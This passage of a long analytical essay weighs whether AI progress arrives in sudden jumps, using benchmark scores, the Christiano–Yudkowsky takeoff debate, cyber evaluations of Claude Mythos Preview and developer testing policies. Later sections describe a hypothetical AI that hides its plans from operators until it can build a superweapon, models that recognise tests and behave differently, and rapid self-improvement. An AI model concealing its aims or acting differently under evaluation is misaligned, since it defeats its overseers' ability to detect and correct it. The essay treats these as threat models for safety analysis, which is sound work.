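| Both steps together | 19.4 | 13.1 | 4.9 |

The lower rates are the right ones for judging the jump as of late 2024, and at those rates the two steps together are worth 13 to 19 months. The 14-point column is appropriate if the reasoning models are treated as the start of a new trend. They did start one, as well as being a jump, since the faster pace has continued for two years. This fits the pattern Grace noticed in older technologies, where jumps and lasting changes in the rate of progress tend to occur together.

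After o1, the median gain was two points, or less than two months of progress. The largest gain was GPT-5.5 Pro's 3.2 points, or nearly three months. Epoch's 90% interval for that model runs from 159 to 165, so most of these gains are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. By contrast, the intervals for o1-mini and o1 don't overlap.

Competition has also made it hard for any company to get far ahead. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the lead changed 17 times after February 2024 and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for around a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and o1 had the second-longest lead.

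GPT-4 may have been a larger step than o1, but the table starts with GPT-4 and doesn't show an earlier model for comparison. The closest comparison is the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 113, or 13 points less than GPT-4. At 8 points a year, that gap equals about 20 months of progress. This estimate is very rough, because GPT-4's interval runs from 121 to 130 and Globaia, which publishes a dashboard based on Epoch's data, later showed GPT-4 at 122. That score would reduce the gap to about 13 months.

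Christiano himself compared a new model with the best one from six months earlier. When o1 came out, that was GPT-4o, which was 14 points behind. Record holders since then have been 6 to 11 points ahead of the best model from six months before. By the rough rule that five points doubles the time horizon, GPT-4o could do tasks a seventh as long as o1 could, and the older models in the later cases could do tasks between about a fifth and a little under half as long as the newer ones could. These are big differences for six months. But the older models were already on the market and useful for shorter versions of the same work, which makes them quite unlike Christiano's chimpanzee.

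The list has grown since September. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on its Epoch page, 4.5 points above Claude Fable 5. By November, according to the newsletter post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 169.8 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 173.4. Fable 5.2's 3.6-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is about three months of progress. Epoch's trend line, extended to mid-November, gives about 168, so Fable 5.2 was four or five months ahead of the trend, close to the top of the range Epoch would expect for a new record holder. That may overstate its lead, because Epoch re-estimates every score when it adds new tests and models. GPT-4's score later fell by about four points, which is more than Fable 5.2's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon.

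### Size, reinforcement learning and time to answer

In several families on Epoch's list, one company built models of different sizes in much the same way. Comparing these models directly tests the second premise, that the cruder model is close to the larger one in capability. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on the same amount of text, so the 70-billion-parameter version used about ten times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter version. The smaller model scored 98.4 and the larger one 113.6. In the later Llama 3.1 family, the scores were 115.4 at 8 billion parameters, 125.5 at 70 billion and 129.0 at 405 billion.

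If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute between these sizes, a model with a quarter of the compute would trail by about nine points in the Llama 2 family, six or seven in the lower part of the Llama 3.1 range, and about three in the upper part. At 14 points a year, those gaps equal between two and eight months of progress. The intervals for the small models are wide, but none of these gaps looks like the difference between a nearly useless model and a transformative one.

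GPT-3 predates Epoch's index, whose extended version goes back only to December 2021. Under the corrected loss formula, 300 times the compute would remove about 64% of the reducible loss. GPT-3's most striking gain was in learning new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Its performance also jumped on some tasks, such as three-digit addition, but stayed at chance level on other simple ones, such as the Word in Context test.

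GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, had about three times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. It scored 137.6, 11 points more than the original GPT-4. Judging by the Llama 3.1 family, three times the compute would account for only two to five of those points. Two years of better data and methods probably account for much of the rest. GPT-4.5 was about four months ahead of Epoch's trend for models without reasoning, but five points behind o1, which had come out ten weeks earlier. By April, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had matched GPT-4.5's score almost exactly.

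The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained network as DeepSeek-V3, so comparing the two helps show what reasoning adds. R1's training used reinforcement learning, plus some worked examples. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 less than four weeks later. That gain of 6.6 points is as large as the step to o1-mini, and it required no new pretraining. The method didn't guarantee a jump, since Google's first reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash gained only about one point.

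OpenAI had found a source of progress that it could scale up separately from pretraining. This somewhat resembles the argument for a jump, in which someone with plenty of hardware suddenly finds a much better use for it. But the first attempt was limited. OpenAI released o1-preview before o1 and o1 before o3, and other companies had reasoning models within months. The discovery led to a series of steps over the following two years rather than a single enormous jump.

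The effect of computation at the time of answering is harder to separate, because reasoning models learn to use it during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Pro models give some indication, since they spend more computation on each question than the standard versions. The Pro version scored higher than the standard one by 0.5 points for o3, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. These differences are within the uncertainty of the scores, and even the largest equals less than three months of progress. A developer can also sell this kind of gain without training a larger model, so it needn't reflect a large increase in training compute.

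### Claude Mythos Preview

The hardest recent case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026. Estimates of its lead over the trend range from less than a month to seven months, depending on the tests and trend line used.

Much of the argument is about hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network in which an attack takes 32 steps. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up when performance was already improving rapidly.

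AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened this to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI found Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. It was unclear whether this was a one-off or the start of a new trend.

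The increase from no completed attacks to three may reflect only a small gain in reliability. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 of the 32 steps, and its best attempt reached 28. If every step were equally hard and the first failure ended the attempt, a model that averaged 16 steps would have about a 95.3% chance of completing each step it tried and would finish 22% of its attempts. A model that finished 30% would have a 96.3% chance at each step. Real steps differ in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative.

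Ten attempts is also a small sample. If both models were equally good and finished three attempts between them, there would be about a one-in-ten chance that Mythos Preview had finished all three.

The blog post *How good is Mythos?*, written a month after the announcement, makes the strongest statistical case against a big jump. It fits trends to several public cyber tests and, with the results pooled, puts Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of trend. GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month, was about 1.4 months ahead. On CyberGym, which asks models to crash programs with known weaknesses, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, almost exactly on trend, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%.

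Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a different conclusion in June, when it combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index and put Mythos seven months ahead.

| Measure | Months ahead of trend | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled cyber tests, *How good is Mythos?* | 0.75 | 90th percentile 2.6 |
| General ability on Epoch's usual tests, same post | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
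| General ability on a modified set of tests, same post | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Anthropic's own version of the general index, same post | 5 to 7 | |
| Epoch's cyber index | 7 | 3 to 13 |

Part of the disagreement comes from testing different versions of the model. Some evaluators used an early checkpoint, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Epoch puts GPT-5.5 three months ahead of trend and the April version seven months ahead, so later training may have added about four months of progress to one model. The April version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a harder AISI simulation that no other model had finished at the time of Epoch's analysis.

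Epoch also had two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which left more room for improvement and separated the models clearly. In several of the early comparisons, both models scored near the maximum, so a large difference in ability would have produced only a small difference in scores. For exploiting known weaknesses, Epoch's later estimate therefore seems better.

The evidence for a jump is weaker for finding vulnerabilities. Twenty-one organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos, according to *The Epoch Brief*. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in credits for this work, and older models might have found many of the same bugs with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, had already run other AI tools on it, and Mythos Preview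 found one more vulnerability, of low severity.

*How good is Mythos?* estimates a jump in general ability of five to seven months by fitting a trend to scores on Anthropic's index, which compares Mythos Preview only with earlier Anthropic models. When other companies' models are included, the estimate falls to one or two months. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus likewise argued in May that Mythos Preview was not far off trend on Epoch's index. Both comparisons can be right, because a company can improve greatly on its own earlier models while mostly catching up with its rivals. The frontier advances only by the amount that the new model surpasses the rivals' models.

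The cause of the step is unknown because Anthropic hasn't disclosed Mythos Preview's size or training compute. The model's price is only a weak clue to its training compute. A high price could reflect a very large network, but it could also reflect scarcity, since only selected partners could buy access. Anthropic charged less than half as much for the successor, Mythos 5, even though it was an upgrade. Mythos 5 was priced at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

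### ARC-AGI-3

In 2026, scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, rose from near zero to most of the available marks in about six months. The test puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve, and the model has to explore and work out what to do.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the standard harness | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
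| about 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.2 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 1.3 |

The harness is the software that gives the model the task and sends the model's moves back to the test. The June score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the 7.8% from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the 30.2% from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

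The last column gives the log-odds of each score, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score as a fraction. Under Epoch's formula for a single test, log-odds rise linearly with ability. In percentage points, the jump to Astra is by far the largest, at 32. In log-odds, every jump is between about 0.8 and 1.7, and the two largest came earlier, from Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.6 Sol and from Sol to Opus 5.

Opus 5 still arrived surprisingly soon after Sol. Up to early July, log-odds had risen by about 0.8 a month. Opus 5 gained 1.6, or two months' progress, about two weeks after OpenAI released Sol. By AI Impacts' method, that is a discontinuity of about six weeks, although three and a half months is a very short trend to measure against.

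The intermediate models came from competing companies. Within Anthropic's Opus line alone, the score rose from 1.5% to 30.2% in eight weeks. The gain had little to do with general ability, since Opus 5 scores only half a point above Sol on Epoch's index. ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning and reported that Opus 5 completed five public environments that no model had beaten.

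Changing the harness can affect scores more than changing the model. ARC Prize also runs the test with a harness that uses the developer's own tools for managing what the model remembers. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives scores of 98.6% for Astra and 97.7% for Fable 5.2 with this harness. In log-odds, Astra gains 3.7 from the different harness, more than twice the largest step between successive models in the table. The difference between Opus 5's 30% in July and Astra's 99% in September is therefore mostly due to the change of harness.

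### Where the measures run out

METR's time horizons should be a better guide to practical effects than exam scores, because they are based on tasks like those people do at work. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR later corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

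METR could report only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because it considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. Extrapolating from Opus 4.6 with a doubling time of about four months gives a horizon of 17 hours two months later, so the result is consistent with no jump. It is also consistent with a true horizon of 48 hours, which would have put the model six months ahead of the trend.

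According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the tests behind Epoch's general index include almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a leap in hacking ability could leave the general score nearly unchanged.

Robotics may be another such case. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% on RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, and that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% about ten weeks later. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. Anthropic reports that the model improved even on robot tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. Over the same period, Fable 5.2 gained only a few points on several office and computer-use tests and lost two points on a health test. However, Fable 5.2 beat most but not all AI systems built specially for robots, so the best available robot control may have improved much less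 than Anthropic's models did.

Astra's gains were just as uneven. OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with Astra. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, OpenAI reported a smaller rise, from 65.7% to 72.6%, though Astra also took about half the time per task. If the abilities that matter most for transforming the economy improve together, their improvement should show up in the general index. But if one narrow ability matters most, such as doing AI research without supervision, the relevant jump could come while the general index rises at its usual 14 points a year.

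None of these measures can show whether a jump in 2026 came from a larger training run or from a kink in the compute curve. Outsiders would need to know how much compute each model used, and Epoch AI noted when it introduced the index that such data were much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. A model that looks one month ahead by release date might have used twice its predecessor's compute or fifty times as much. Twice the compute would fit the usual pattern, but fifty times would mean that a huge increase had produced surprisingly little improvement.

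## Whether a cruder model would give useful warning

Since 2024, each new leader on Epoch AI's index has come out within months of another fairly capable model. But the fourth premise of Christiano's reply also requires the cruder model to do something that people notice while they still have time to act. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that they can then test AIs slightly below human level, see how they behave and get governments involved. Without such a warning, researchers will need safety methods that work the first time.

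### Similar models with different effects

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about this in an online chat that began with Yudkowsky's comments on *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky guaranteed that after any sudden takeoff, somebody could look back and find earlier systems that pointed towards the final one, but he didn't expect those systems to have had similar effects on the world.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with an AI whose IQ triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal about its progress on a benchmark. When it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. The rate of improvement is the same in both years, but people with only a vague way of measuring it would notice very little until society was transformed.

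Christiano's general answer is that developers optimise for usefulness. If the ability to learn any subject is enormously valuable, he argues, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it as early as possible, so the first AI to have it will be poor in other ways. The same essay on the debate compares evolution, which didn't select for technical skill, to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When the chief executive opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions. A company that cared about profit wouldn't have gone years without one.

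This answer works well for abilities that developers know about and can measure, especially when a company enlarges a model it already sells, because customers will have complained about whatever the old model couldn't do. It is weaker for an ability that nobody has thought to look for.

A small technical gain can be worth a great deal if it crosses a threshold. For example, a slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that people who expect such a payoff will put more effort into reaching it, and the extra effort will offset much of the gain. Its example is a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel at just over 500 metres a second. If existing guns fire at 100 metres a second, manufacturers will be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster one. Bullet speed jumps, but the price is also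 much higher, so buyers see no huge jump in value for money.

Suppose the first AI able to do a $200,000-a-year job without help costs $20 million a year to run. If the cost falls tenfold every year, employers would have two years of excellent warning before they had any financial reason to replace anyone.

AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. Nuclear weapons seem to fit, since their explosive power per dollar showed no clear jump. But that isn't very reassuring, because they still made it possible for a single aircraft to destroy a city, regardless of the bomb's cost. The argument also assumes that people know roughly where the threshold is, since they wouldn't spend extra to reach it if they hadn't imagined the payoff.

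Overtaking humans might itself be a threshold while humans do most of the work. AI Impacts doubts this because people differ widely in skill and a machine's advantage over them varies by task.

Regulation could also hide a cruder model's abilities. Yudkowsky points out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes most of the time. He expects AI that could drive cars safely to wait years for permission, and thinks the world might end first. Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors leave plenty of room for improvement, and that he would be surprised if every country refused to build them.

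Software faces far fewer legal barriers, and it has been a fairly good test of the two views. OpenAI released Codex, a model that writes computer code, in 2021. Christiano thought at the time that it wasn't yet useful, and he expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants". Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Since then, the tasks that models can complete have lengthened from minutes to many hours, over a long series of models that people could buy. That is much closer to what Christiano described, although Yudkowsky's view didn't rule it out.

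Yudkowsky also suggests that a cruder model might have little effect because it chooses to wait. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing would expect its operators to catch it, so it would do nothing alarming until it could hide everything. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI that has an IQ of 200 and needs an IQ of 800 to build a superweapon. If its IQ doubles every six months, it has to avoid suspicion for a year, during which its owners underestimate it. This could happen through scaling alone, without a new method or self-improvement, but only if the weaker AI has such plans and hides them well. Less capable AIs would presumably try and fail, but Yudkowsky expects operators to misread the evidence. They would see an AI avoiding actions they consider bad and conclude that it was well behaved.

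### Chain reactions

Yudkowsky's best-known example is the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, which physicists built at the University of Chicago. He says that an hour earlier, the pile could almost sustain one. Physicists had also experimented with earlier nuclear systems, but those produced little net power.

Whether a pile sustains a reaction depends on its multiplication factor *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies out, and each initial fission leads to a total of

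$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

fissions, including itself. That is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Anyone with a neutron counter would therefore see the readings climb steeply as the pile approached the critical point. People hoping to light a city would notice no difference. An almost critical pile gives excellent warning to specialists who know what to measure, and almost none to everyone else.

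Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to an AI that improves itself. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that a factor of 0.999 and a factor of 1.001 lead to completely different outcomes, so the mediocre AI might come only a month, or even an hour, before the great one.

How much warning people get also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. After 10,000 rounds, a factor of 0.999 leaves almost nothing of the original improvement, while a factor of 1.001 multiplies it about 22,000 times. In a neutron chain reaction, that many rounds can happen within minutes. If each round of AI improvement requires a new month-long training run, 10,000 rounds would take more than 800 years. A sudden takeoff therefore needs either very short rounds or a factor well above one. At a factor of two, monthly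 rounds would give a thousandfold improvement in ten months. Yudkowsky has short rounds in mind, since an AI could access its own code and run experiments on copies of itself, which humans can't do.

Christiano expects AI to take over AI research gradually. In the debate, he said that AI should overtake humans as a source of progress when the two are about equally fast. He saw no reason for the change to wait until AI could double its capability in ten seconds while humans needed a year. Once AI had made the whole field move twice as fast, he suggested, it might take another six months to double the speed again, then three months, and so on. Those intervals add up to 12 months:

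$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + \dots = 12.$$

The series can't continue forever, but it shows how little time a smooth process may leave. Even on Christiano's view, people who wait until AI has doubled the speed of AI research may have only about a year.

AI Impacts is more sceptical of the whole idea. It observes that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. It would take the argument seriously if there were strong reasons to expect an unusually fast and lasting loop.

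The danger from this kind of self-improvement comes after a training run, if the company uses the finished model for AI research and each improved model helps to build the next. Training a bigger model on a fixed recipe doesn't start that process during the run, because the unfinished model isn't redesigning its own training.

### AlphaGo and the boardroom

A precursor can share nearly all of a later system's technology without sharing its abilities. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaGo added only a few ideas to many existing ones, such as the standard ways of training networks, yet it broke the trend in computer Go. An earlier system with 19 of 20 crucial ideas needn't be 95% as intelligent. He makes the same point about companies, asking which one had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and reached 10% of Amazon's value.

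The Amazon comparison mixes capability with market share. Customers tend to choose the best shop, so a slightly worse one may sell far less. A cruder AI could likewise earn little money and still be nearly as capable as its successor. That would weaken Christiano's argument about profits, but people who tested the AI would still get a warning.

AlphaGo is a better example for Yudkowsky. Christiano attributes its jump, like AlphaZero's, largely to the size of DeepMind's team, and thinks it amounted to only a few years of progress. He expected investment in AI to become so large that nobody could easily pull ahead this way. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Competition has since become intense, and several companies have taken turns at the top of Epoch's index, so a jump like AlphaGo's is more likely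 in a neglected area of AI than in the models those companies sell.

Yudkowsky gave another analogy, of an AI system that works only after someone tells its developers about a particular training trick. Christiano agreed that this would happen all the time to individual projects, but thought it would rarely happen at the frontier, where developers have already found the easy improvements.

Yudkowsky's boardroom objection is directly about scaling. He accepts that a slightly worse AI may exist before an incredibly intelligent one, but he argues that it may not be the one whose exciting results lead a board to spend $100 million on a larger version. Suppose a researcher changes a company's mediocre system and produces a startling demonstration, and the board then pays for a hundred times the compute. The mediocre system came first, as Christiano predicted, but nobody had reason to expect what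 followed.

This objection was more plausible when $100 million was a bold bet. Scaling up a hundredfold from Grok 4 would cost about $50 billion, and a board that approves that much will normally have seen a lot of evidence from smaller models, including what customers pay for them. The objection still applies to a new method that is cheap to scale up at first.

### A new kind of AI that starts out unimpressive

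Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, expects such a method. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the human brain uses a fairly simple learning method that nobody has yet discovered and that language models lack. He expects a different kind of AI, not language models, to reach superintelligence soon after it first does anything impressive. By superintelligence, he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field.

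Byrnes argues that language models become useful quickly because they imitate human writing, but existing human knowledge then sets a natural ceiling. A brain-like AI would have to learn from nothing, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go. Most of the difficulty would come before it could use language well or do intellectual work that language models can't. Anything that might block it from superintelligence would probably have blocked it earlier too. Byrnes therefore guesses that going from the first clearly relevant results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most two calendar years. He doesn't rule out a single training run passing both points in the same week.

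Until then, the new AI would be worse than language models at almost everything, so few people would buy it or take an interest in it. Byrnes doubts that even its developers would use it. With so many easy improvements available, an engineer would do better to work on the next version than to turn the current one into a product.

He also expects it to need very little compute, about a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. Compared with GPT-4, that is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or a fifteenth of GPT-3's total. Ten H100 chips could do that in about two months. Cruder versions would need so little compute that plenty of people could train them, so the first premise would easily hold. But they would look like dull research projects, so the fourth premise would fail.

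A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that people would notice a weaker version first. The commenter expects researchers to combine an early, inefficient form of the new method with language models, which would make its contribution look like part of the existing trend. Researchers could also get useful results sooner by training it to rely more on imitating humans than brains do. The method would probably work first at enormous scale. The commenter expects someone with a big cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

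Byrnes challenges gradualists to name a bottleneck that would leave the AI impressive but keep it from becoming superintelligent, even after hundreds of person-years of work. The commenter names efficiency. The first versions might need a thousand times as much compute as a brain to match top human experts, and closing that gap would take time. Language models arguably have a simple core too, since a 30-page guide could explain most of it, but it took many years of research to get them this far.

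The two sides also read the history of Go differently. AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of a training run. Because a single run can exaggerate the speed of progress, the commenter allows for that and estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. At the recent growth rate of five times a year, that increase would take about 2 to 3.5 years. But if the starting point is one gaming chip, the increase need not take years, because a company could rent 300 chips the same afternoon.

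So the disagreement depends heavily on how much compute the first working version needs. The commenter's account fits the history of AI better, since researchers have usually got new abilities to work with a lot of compute before finding ways to use less. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential, though he offers wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as inventions that could have come much earlier. The smooth progress of language models is only weak evidence against him, because he expects the jump to come from something else. His argument is a reason to worry about a new method, but it has little bearing on what happens when a company enlarges the kind of model it already has.

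### Testing the cruder model in time

Signs of a dangerous ability in a cruder model give useful warning only if somebody looks for them. Several developers have published safety policies that set out when they will test their models. The early versions tied tests to effective compute, because a model's abilities tend to grow with it. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a test after every fourfold increase, including during a training run. OpenAI's 2023 framework used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for a sixfold one. Such rules require developers to test cruder models even if they don't plan to sell them.

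The table shows what the intervals would mean in practice. The third column assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year, close to Davidson's estimate. The last two columns describe a steady 100-day run with 100 times the effective compute of the previous model.

| Developer | Interval | Months between tests | Tests during the run | Day of the last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2023) | 2 times | 3.6 | 6 | 64 |
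| Anthropic (2023) | 4 times | 7.2 | 3 | 64 |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | 6 times | 9.3 | 2 | 36 |

Under the fourfold rule, the tests would fall on days 4, 16 and 64. The day 4 test would be nearly useless, because the checkpoint may well be worse than the previous model. It has had four times as much compute, but it belongs to a much larger network that has barely started training. Even on day 64, a checkpoint will usually be weaker than a finished model with the same compute. It also hasn't had the reinforcement learning that brings out many of a model's abilities. Developers can partly correct for this by giving a copy of the checkpoint some quick extra training before testing it.

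A developer also needs a margin, because if it stops only when a test finds a dangerous ability, it may already have trained almost a full testing interval past the dangerous level. If it tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, the alarm has to go off at an ability expected in a model with at most a quarter of the dangerous amount. The developer has to forecast what such a model can do, and an error in that forecast could make the alarm go off too late. If the dangerous ability has a sharp threshold, a model with a quarter of the required compute may show no sign of it.

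Effective compute is hard to define when new methods arrive. A rule that counted only pretraining would have missed the gain from DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also called for tests at least every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), but R1 came out less than four weeks after the model it was based on.

Testing on fixed dates would work worst if AI began to speed up its own development. If a company tested every six months, starting when research had doubled in speed, then on Christiano's schedule the speed would have doubled again by the second test. By the third, all the doublings in the schedule would have happened. Scheduling tests by effective compute would help only if the company could tell how much its algorithms had improved, and it may not know that until it has tested the new model.

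Some tests need to happen before release, because a company can use a model for its own research long before selling the model. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered major AI agents that the company used only internally, and required safeguards during development for models at its highest risk level. Google DeepMind extended its rules to some large internal uses in September 2025. By then, Anthropic had lengthened its time limit for fine-tuning to six months. Companies often revise these policies, so any interval they set applies only until the next revision.

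Models may also recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, which makes a reassuring result less informative. Byrnes argues that an AI that keeps learning while people use it might fail a test because it doesn't yet understand something, then work it out a week later. A team that trains a brain-like AI on ten chips may have no testing policy.

### What people outside the company see

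Progress across a series of models can look gradual to the people who train them but sudden to everyone else. When Yudkowsky called Codex a surprisingly big step, he said he was comparing it with the coding assistants people had used before, not with earlier prototypes inside OpenAI. Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly overall but agreed that the visible steps would depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release something.

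A company could finish a better model every four months, each five points higher on Epoch's index, but release only every third one. Outsiders would see no change for a year and then a gain of 15 points. By AI Impacts' method, this would not be a discontinuity, because 15 points is about a year's normal progress and a year has passed. But the company's employees would have known about a model five points better than anything on sale eight months before the release, and one ten points better four months before it, while the public would have had no warning.

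Competition discourages companies from holding back good models, because a rival could release one first. This pressure is weaker if every leading company holds back for similar reasons, such as fear of misuse.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, was an intermediate case. The public knew it existed, and outside researchers could measure some of its abilities. But several of them had tested a weaker early checkpoint, so readers of their results could easily have underestimated the model the partners had. Restricting a dangerous model may well be right, but it leaves everyone else more dependent on the developer's account of it.

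People who do get a warning may not act on it. Christiano expected incredibly powerful AI to arrive in a world where strange things were already happening and everyone was probably alarmed. Yudkowsky replied that Covid certainly alarmed rich countries, but they didn't rush to build more factories once they had most of the vaccines they needed. He also argued that reactions needn't be proportional to events. If somebody had flown a small plane into a building and killed 100 people a year before the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments wouldn't have responded with a small fraction of what they did after those attacks.

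He expected the same of AI developers. Some would see an early warning and carry on. If one developer did stop, another would go ahead with a similar model. On that view, a useful warning has to reach several companies, and probably their governments, at about the same time, so a test result that one company keeps to itself isn't enough.
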